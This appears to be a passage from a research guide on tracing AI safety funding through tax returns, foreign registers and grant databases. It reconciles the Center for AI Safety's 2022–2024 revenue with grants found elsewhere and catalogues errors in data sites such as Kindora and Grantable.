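The recipient's tax return helps only a little in identifying who gave money through an LLC. The public copy would name the LLC if the recipient is a private foundation, but not if it is a public charity. Even a private foundation's return might not name the person who owns the LLC.

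Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which is also an LLC, could make this gap much larger. A grant from the fund to a US charity would raise the charity's reported income, but readers would learn the source only if Anthropic or the charity disclosed it.

### Advocacy bodies

A 501(c)(4) organization lists its US grants on its Form 990, so they are much easier to find than an LLC's. One example is the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, formerly the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. The table shows the fund's clearest AI grants from the latest year in Kindora's copy of its data.

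| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | General support | $2,948,728 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | General support | $400,000 |
| Players Philanthropy Fund | AI policy research in the EU and Latin America | $110,000 |
| Future Tech Insights | Public understanding of AI safety | $100,000 |
| Ashgro | AI safety community-building | $31,495 |
| Virtue AI | Prizes at the NeurIPS 2024 conference | $30,000 |
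| Total | | $3,620,223 |

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington group that advocates for AI regulation, received more than 80% of this money. ARI is also a 501(c)(4), so its return would include the grant in its income without naming the Action Fund. A researcher would have to search other funders' returns for ARI's name to find the grant.

Kindora labels these grants 2025, but they probably come from the 2024 return. Kindora lists them with total expenses of $58.6 million, the figure ProPublica gives for 2024, and the NeurIPS prizes were for the 2024 conference. Kindora also names the source as Form 990-PF, which a 501(c)(4) does not file, so the amounts are worth confirming in the original Form 990.

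Kindora lists 29 grants for the year, on AI and everything else, totaling $16.8 million. The Action Fund's other $41.8 million in expenses could include grants abroad, contracts, staff, political spending or grants missing from Kindora's copy. The return can narrow this down, because 501(c)(4) organizations must report the amount of grants within each of their three largest programs. Partnership on AI's *2024 990 form* (2026) reproduces the standard wording of this requirement. Part IX also separates US grants from foreign ones for the whole organization.

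#### The donors behind the Action Fund

Kindora lists the Action Fund's revenue for the same year as $83.2 million. InfluenceWatch, a site critical of left-leaning funders, describes the Action Fund as the political arm of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's giving. The couple are the most likely source of the money, but Good Ventures reported no transfers to the Action Fund in the year to June 2023. If they gave personally, their gifts would not appear in any grant list.

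The Action Fund therefore discloses the last step of the payment but not the one before it. When an individual gives directly to an advocacy group, even the last step goes undisclosed. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list shows $772,000 from Tallinn in 2025 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Center's advocacy arm. If he paid it himself, only that list or another voluntary disclosure would show that the money came from him.

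When an advocacy group spends money on elections, campaign finance filings show what it spent and often which candidate it supported or opposed, but they name its donors only in limited cases.

### Foreign charities

British charity regulators publish charities' accounts online, and the regulator for England and Wales is the Charity Commission. The accounts are due within ten months of the charity's year-end, about as long as a US charity can take with an extension. Under British accounting rules, charities should generally name the institutions that receive their larger grants, although some publish the list separately. A British funder's accounts can therefore name a group in Oxford that a US public charity's return would leave out.

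A British charity's accounts usually do not name ordinary donors, so they are a better guide to where its money went than to where it came from. If the donor is another British charity, the donor's accounts may show the donation.

An intermediary's country can determine which rules apply. Tallinn's support for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, went through Founders Pledge, Inc. in the 2025 round. For 2026, the list shows Founders Pledge, Ltd., which appears to be the British branch. Its accounts might name the think tank, but the US charity's return would not.

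Other countries have their own registers and rules. The 2026 round includes about $1.5 million for Stichting PauseAI, a Dutch foundation that campaigns to pause AI development, and up to $970,000 from Tallinn for the Singapore AI Safety Hub. US filings would not show either group's income, so a reader has to check what each group publishes in its own country.

The EU asks nonprofit groups in its lobbying register, the Transparency Register, to name each contributor that gave more than €10,000 and more than 10% of their budget. These disclosures can reveal a large donor whose name a US public charity withholds from its Form 990. Smaller donors remain unnamed, and groups that do not lobby EU institutions have no reason to register.

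### Companies and governments

A company that pays for safety research from its own budget does not file a list of grants. The public record is usually an announcement by the company or the recipient, and these announcements often give a program's total but not the amount for each grantee.

Contracts are harder to follow. An AI company might pay a nonprofit $500,000 to test a model before release. The nonprofit would report the fee on its return as part of its program service revenue, but would not have to name the company. A large figure on that line is a good reason to ask who the customers are, especially if the nonprofit presents itself as an independent evaluator.

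Governments usually publish more. USAspending.gov, the US government's spending database, lists federal grants and contracts by recipient, agency, amount and date, though many classified contracts are not public. For university research, the National Science Foundation's award pages also name the lead researcher and describe the project, which a tax return rarely does.

Manifund's Trace includes data from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the OpenAI Foundation and recipients' own disclosures, so it can include grants that a search of tax returns would miss. It also includes estimates, which it describes as "best guesses", for funders that do not report their donations. Any total taken from Trace should show those estimates separately from recorded payments.

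### Safety companies and investments

Some AI safety groups are companies, and a group can become one after years of receiving grants through a charity. In its 2024 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed $251,000 for Apollo Research through Rethink Priorities, a US charity whose return would include the grant in its income. In 2026 the fund listed $315,000 for the group, but the recipient was Apollo Research PBC, a for-profit company with no public return.

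A US foundation or advocacy body must still name any US company that it gives a grant above the reporting threshold, as the Action Fund did with Virtue AI. If an individual makes the grant instead, it may not appear in a public tax filing from either the donor or the company. In the 2024 hardware round, for example, Tallinn provided $1,229,000 for two projects at Earendil, LLC.

Investments differ from grants because the investor receives something in return. Tallinn led Anthropic's Series A, an early funding round, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of his Wikipedia article. He invested privately, so no charity return would list his shares. If a private foundation had bought them directly, they could appear in its investment schedule.

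A foundation can also make a program-related investment, meaning a loan or share purchase whose main purpose is charitable. Good Ventures reported none in the year to June 2023, so it was probably not supporting AI safety companies this way.

Company records sometimes help trace this money. US startups that raise money privately often file Form D with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The form gives the amount raised and the number of investors but doesn't list their names. Britain's company register, Companies House, publishes the names of private companies' shareholders, though a shareholder may itself be a fund.

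Investments are best kept out of a total for grants. An investor may get the money back with a large profit and then give some of it away, so adding the investment to the later grants could count the same money twice. An investment in a company like Anthropic also pays for much more than safety research, and the amount invested does not show how the company divided it.

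## Adding up the funding of one organization or of the whole field

Different ways of adding up the Center for AI Safety's funding give $6.4 million, $13.0 million and $33.0 million. Longterm Wiki (2026) used to list $6.4 million because it counted only grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It now lists $33.0 million, the Center's total revenue from its formation in 2022 through 2024. Searching other organizations' tax returns for grants to the Center finds $13.0 million and shows who gave it. Comparing that total with the Center's revenue shows how much the search missed.

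### Searching other organizations' returns

A search by recipient starts with the Center's EIN, 88-1751310. Private foundations' grant lists have no EINs, so a data site has to match those grants by name. Intellispect lists the Center as *Center For Artificial Intelligence Safety Inc*, while Good Ventures' return uses "Center for AI Safety", so it helps to search for both names.

Grantable finds 12 grants from nine funders:

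| Funder | Grants | Year label | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures Foundation | 2 | 2023 | $9,185,729 |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation (SVCF) | 2 | 2023 and 2024 | $2,505,740 |
| Georgetown University | 1 | 2024 | $360,869 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 1 | 2024 | $333,333 |
| Vanguard Charitable | 1 | 2024 | $216,000 |
| Manifold for Charity (Manifund) | 1 | 2024 | $190,000 |
| Daffy Charitable Fund | 2 | 2023 and 2024 | $100,000 |
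| Vivian & Paul Olum Charitable Foundation | 1 | 2024 | $100,000 |
| Good Forever Foundation | 1 | 2024 | $1,000 |
| Total | 12 | | $12,992,671 |

Good Ventures supplied 71% of this money in two payments, $5,160,000 and $4,025,729, both listed in Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023. OpenAI's return lists the $333,333. A reader can confirm 73% of the total from these two returns, and SVCF's return would bring that to 93%.

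Georgetown describes its $360,869 payment to the Center as a "subaward", which usually means that the university received a larger research grant and passed part of it on. If so, the original funder is missing from the table. The subaward belongs in a total for the Center, but a total for the whole field should not include both the subaward and the original grant.

The $190,000 from Manifund's US charity paid for work on WMDP, which became a widely used benchmark for AI models. According to *Regranting in 2026*, a PhD student and an undergraduate used the money to hire consultants, who helped develop the benchmark's 3,600 questions about hazardous knowledge, such as how to make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Manifund lets chosen experts direct some of its money, and Dan Hendrycks, the Center's own director, recommended this grant. The tax return gives the grant's purpose as "Removing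 Hazardous Knowledge from AIs" but does not show who recommended it.

### Grants the search missed

Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety* includes a $909,000 grant from Founders Pledge that is missing from Grantable's list. In the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that Jaan Tallinn give the Center exactly that amount, so he very probably gave it through Founders Pledge.

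If so, SVCF's $1,455,200 payment for 2023 did not include the $909,000, which makes it more likely that most of the payment was the $1,433,000 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended.

Grantable also lacks the $1,096,000 from Founders Pledge that Kindora lists, probably from the 2024 return.

Impala, another data site, lists two funders that Grantable lacks, the National Philanthropic Trust and the DW Gore Family Foundation, but shows no amounts for them without registration. It also gives the Center's largest 2024 grant as more than $1.9 million, while the largest 2024 grant on Grantable is $1,050,540.

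Longterm Wiki attributes about $1.9 million in 2024 to Good Ventures. This may be the same grant, but the Center is missing from two lists of Good Ventures' funding that include smaller amounts. One is Grantable's chart of top recipients for the year to June 2024. The other is Kindora's list of 50 grants, probably for the following year, the smallest of which is $1.49 million.

The $1.9 million could have arrived in smaller payments, under another name, or from the National Philanthropic Trust, which holds one of Coefficient Giving's donor-advised funds. Until someone finds the money in a return, leaving it out of the total is safest.

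### Subtracting the grants from the Center's revenue

The Center's unexplained income is its reported income minus the grants found in other returns. In 2022, contributions made up all but $1,560 of its revenue. For 2023 and 2024, Longterm Wiki gives only total revenue, which can include interest and fees, so the unexplained amounts in this table for those years may be a little too high.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
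|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6,660,060 | $16,089,191 | $10,235,085 | $32,984,336 |
| Grants found by Grantable | $0 | $10,690,929 | $2,301,742 | $12,992,671 |
| Remainder | $6,660,060 | $5,398,262 | $7,933,343 | $19,991,665 |

The split between 2022 and 2023 is uncertain. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* dates the $4,025,729 award to April 2023 and mentions earlier support from November 2022, which is probably the $5,160,000 payment. Grantable labels both payments 2023 because Good Ventures' fiscal year ended in June 2023.

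If the Center recorded the $5,160,000 in 2022, the remainder would fall to $1.5 million for 2022 and rise to $10.6 million for 2023. The Center's balance sheet does not show whether it did. The Center had $5.9 million in cash at the end of 2022, enough to include the grant, but that money could have come from someone else. The three-year total is the same either way, so it is the better figure to use.

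Adding the grants that Grantable missed, along with gifts that never appear in a grant schedule, reduces the remainder:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grants found by Grantable | $12,992,671 |
| Two grants from Founders Pledge | $2,005,000 |
| Two gifts from Jaan Tallinn, 2024 | $1,300,000 |
| Not identified | $16,686,665 |
| Revenue, 2022 to 2024 | $32,984,336 |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Initiative Committee listed the two gifts from Tallinn as $1 million and $300,000. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety* names "Center for AI Safety, Inc." as the recipient of the larger gift, so that money was not for the Center's separate advocacy arm. This calculation assumes that the Center recorded both gifts and both Founders Pledge grants by the end of 2024.

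About half of the Center's revenue still has no identified source. It could include:

- **Gifts from individuals, companies and foreign donors.**
- **Small grants** that fall below the reporting threshold.
- **Grants the data sites missed**, such as any from the National Philanthropic Trust.
- **Grants from another year.** The funder and the Center may have recorded the same grant in different years.
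- **Income other than gifts.** The Center had $12.6 million in assets in 2024, which could have earned a few hundred thousand dollars in interest.

The Center's 2022 return reported no government grants, no noncash gifts and nothing from related organizations, according to Intellispect. All $6,658,500 was on the line for other contributions, so that year's unexplained money came from private donors. One place to look for it is the archived grant list of the FTX Future Fund, which supported AI safety work in 2022. The same lines in the 2023 and 2024 returns would show whether the Center received any government money later.

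Counting the same grant twice, or including a grant that the Center recorded in an earlier year, can also make the remainder too small. If the grants add up to more than the recipient's contributions, one of these errors is the likely reason.

### Scaling up to the whole field

The same method works for the whole field, but it needs the IRS's bulk files instead of one recipient's page on a data site.

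1. **Collect the grant lists.** Take Schedule I from each Form 990 and Part XIV from each Form 990-PF. The XML files cover only returns that organizations filed electronically, and ProPublica notes that Amazon Web Services also has the releases from before October 2021.
2. **Keep one return for each organization and period.** An amended return usually repeats the whole grant list, so keeping both versions would double that funder's giving.
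3. **Match the recipients.** This takes a list of AI safety groups with their EINs, former names and fiscal sponsors.
4. **Decide which grants count.** Labeling each grant is better than labeling each recipient, because universities and fiscal sponsors receive money for many causes.
5. **Remove regranted money.** Count each dollar at only one point in the chain.
6. **Put the years on the same basis.** Use the dates on the return, not a data site's label. Totals covering several years are safer than annual ones.

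A list of known groups will miss new ones, so it helps to search the purpose column for keywords too. The search should match "AI" only as a whole word, or it would also find Good Ventures' $4.5 million grant for diagnosing diseases that affect the "brain" and another about policymaking at "USAID".

Copying text from a PDF can also break words apart. In one copy of Good Ventures' return, "artificial" is split into four pieces in the line for a $92,000 grant to the Brookings Institution, so a search for that word would miss the grant. The XML version should avoid this problem.

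The result will be a minimum for what US charities gave, because some recipients are unnamed and many purposes are too vague to classify.

### Trace and the Donations List Website

Manifund has already done much of this work in Trace. According to *Announcing Trace*, Trace covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding going back to 2003, in more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients.

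Trace relies mostly on records other than tax returns. In late August 2026, Manifund listed 23 sources in use, and three were Form 990 data: one for IRS filings in general, one for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and one for the Lightcone Foundation. The others include funders' own grant lists, recipients' disclosures, older databases and Manifund's estimates for funders that don't report.

Combining these sources can give a more complete list of grants than any one of them. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list includes Tallinn's $1 million gift to the Center for AI Safety, while tax returns show the money from Good Ventures.

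The disadvantage is that these sources overlap. A grant from FLI could enter Trace from FLI's own list, its tax return, the general IRS data or, if the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended it, the fund's list. Many of Tallinn's grants are probably in both the fund's list and his own. Trace's total will be too high unless it counts each duplicated grant only once.

Trace includes many grants for animal welfare and other causes from the databases it imported, so a mistake by the AI that labels most grants could also noticeably change the AI safety total.

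Trace marks Manifund's estimates and lets anyone download all the data, so readers can remove the estimates and add up the rest. They can also submit corrections.

One of Trace's sources is Vipul Naik's Donations List Website, an older project that also collects public records of donations. Manifund calls the site a "spiritual predecessor" to Trace. At Naik's request, Manifund warns that his data is preliminary and that he has not completely vetted it.

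Other projects have reused Naik's data too. *The GiveWiki's Top Picks in AI Safety for the Giving Season* combined it with several funders' lists to find which projects the most successful donors supported. If two databases match on a grant, both may have copied it from Naik. Finding the grant in the funder's tax return or on its website is a better check.

### Comparing Trace's total with the filings

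No one seems to have published a total for the field based only on tax returns, but Good Ventures' returns give a rough idea of how far such a total would fall short of Trace's $2.8 billion.

In Good Ventures' return for the year to June 2023, the most obvious AI grants add up to about $80 million, about a quarter of the grants it paid that year. They include the $16.0 million for RAND that Open Philanthropy also published. Good Ventures' charitable disbursements for all causes were $1.63 billion over the eleven years to June 2024. If a quarter of that went to AI, the returns for those years would contain about $410 million in AI grants, or 15% of Trace's total.

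This estimate is rough because the share for AI probably varied from year to year. But even if every dollar Good Ventures disbursed over those eleven years had gone to AI safety, the total would be about $1.2 billion below Trace's.

Counting other US charities would fill some of the gap. In 2024, OpenAI's nonprofit gave about $6.3 million for AI safety, and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund gave at least $3.6 million for AI work. SVCF and other sponsoring organizations would add more.

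FLI's 2022 return could also add a lot to the total, but that amount would not include the $162.6 million for the related Lightcone Foundation. Trace uses both organizations' returns, so transfers between them are among the first entries to look for in its data.

Trace's total should be higher than the total from the filings even if neither contains errors, because Trace includes funders that don't file US charity returns and its sources run to August 2026.

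A fairer comparison would use a single past year, such as 2023. A reader could download Trace's data for that year, remove the estimates and duplicates, and check which of the remaining grants appear in tax returns. This would show what the filings contribute and what they miss.

Trace is better for roughly estimating the field's size because it includes Tallinn and other large donors, and leaving them out would be a serious error. The original returns are better for a total that readers can check grant by grant.

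### Errors in data sites

Commercial data sites save a lot of time, but their errors can easily end up in a total. The most common error in the examples here is a wrong year. Kindora's *Manifold for Charity* lists the $190,000 grant to the Center for AI Safety under 2025, while Grantable lists it under 2024. Manifund itself dates the grant to January 2024.

The same error affects the other grants on Kindora's page. The 24 grants it labels 2025 add up to $1,577,660, exactly the amount that Manifund's charity reported for US organizations in its 2024 return. Grantable's *Manifold for Charity Inc* also lists 24 grants, but for 2024. Someone who added Grantable's 2024 grants to Kindora's 2025 grants would count all 24 twice.

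The best way to catch this is to add up a site's grants for one year and compare the sum with the totals in the original returns. The comparison also reveals missing grants.

The Center for AI Safety and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund are separate organizations with different EINs. The Action Fund had $3.58 million in revenue in 2024, according to Siviq, so a site that merged the two would overstate the Center's revenue by 35%. A site can also split one organization's grants between two names. Kindora lists both "Ashgro" and "Ashgro Inc" among Manifund's recipients, with $57,367 and $71,820 in the same year, so a reader who searched for only one of them could miss about half the money. Comparing EINs solves both problems when the funder is a public charity.

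GrantExec places one of Good Ventures' two grants to the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco and the other in "Palto Alto". The original return gives the San Francisco address for both, and the misspelling "Palto Alto" appears in the address of another recipient, Convergent Research. GrantExec seems to have attached addresses to the wrong grants, so its totals by state are probably wrong too. Its names, purposes and amounts for both grants to the Center are correct.

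Kindora gives $325,409 as the median grant from Manifund's charity, but that figure is based on just five grants, which Kindora labels 2024. The median of the 24 newer grants is about $40,500, so a group that relied on Kindora's figure when planning an application could ask for far too much.

The table lists other errors and ways to spot them.

| Error | Example | How to spot it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate return | ProPublica warns that two download links for a year may mean an amended return | Look for the same EIN, dates and grants twice |
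| Incomplete list | Grantable's top ten Good Ventures recipients for 2024 all begin with a number or a letter from A to D | Check the names' initials and compare the number of grants with the return |
| False zero | Lucido gives the Center's 2024 expenses as $0 | Look for contradictions, such as the $321,000 paid to its executive director |
| Old data | Cause IQ's latest return for the Center is from 2022 | Check the period of the latest return |
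| Wrong form | Kindora gives Form 990-PF as the source for Manifund's charity, which files Form 990 | Open the original return |
| Contradictory summary | Kindora's page on Good Ventures has the label "Accepts unsolicited proposals" and text stating the opposite | Check the funder's website |
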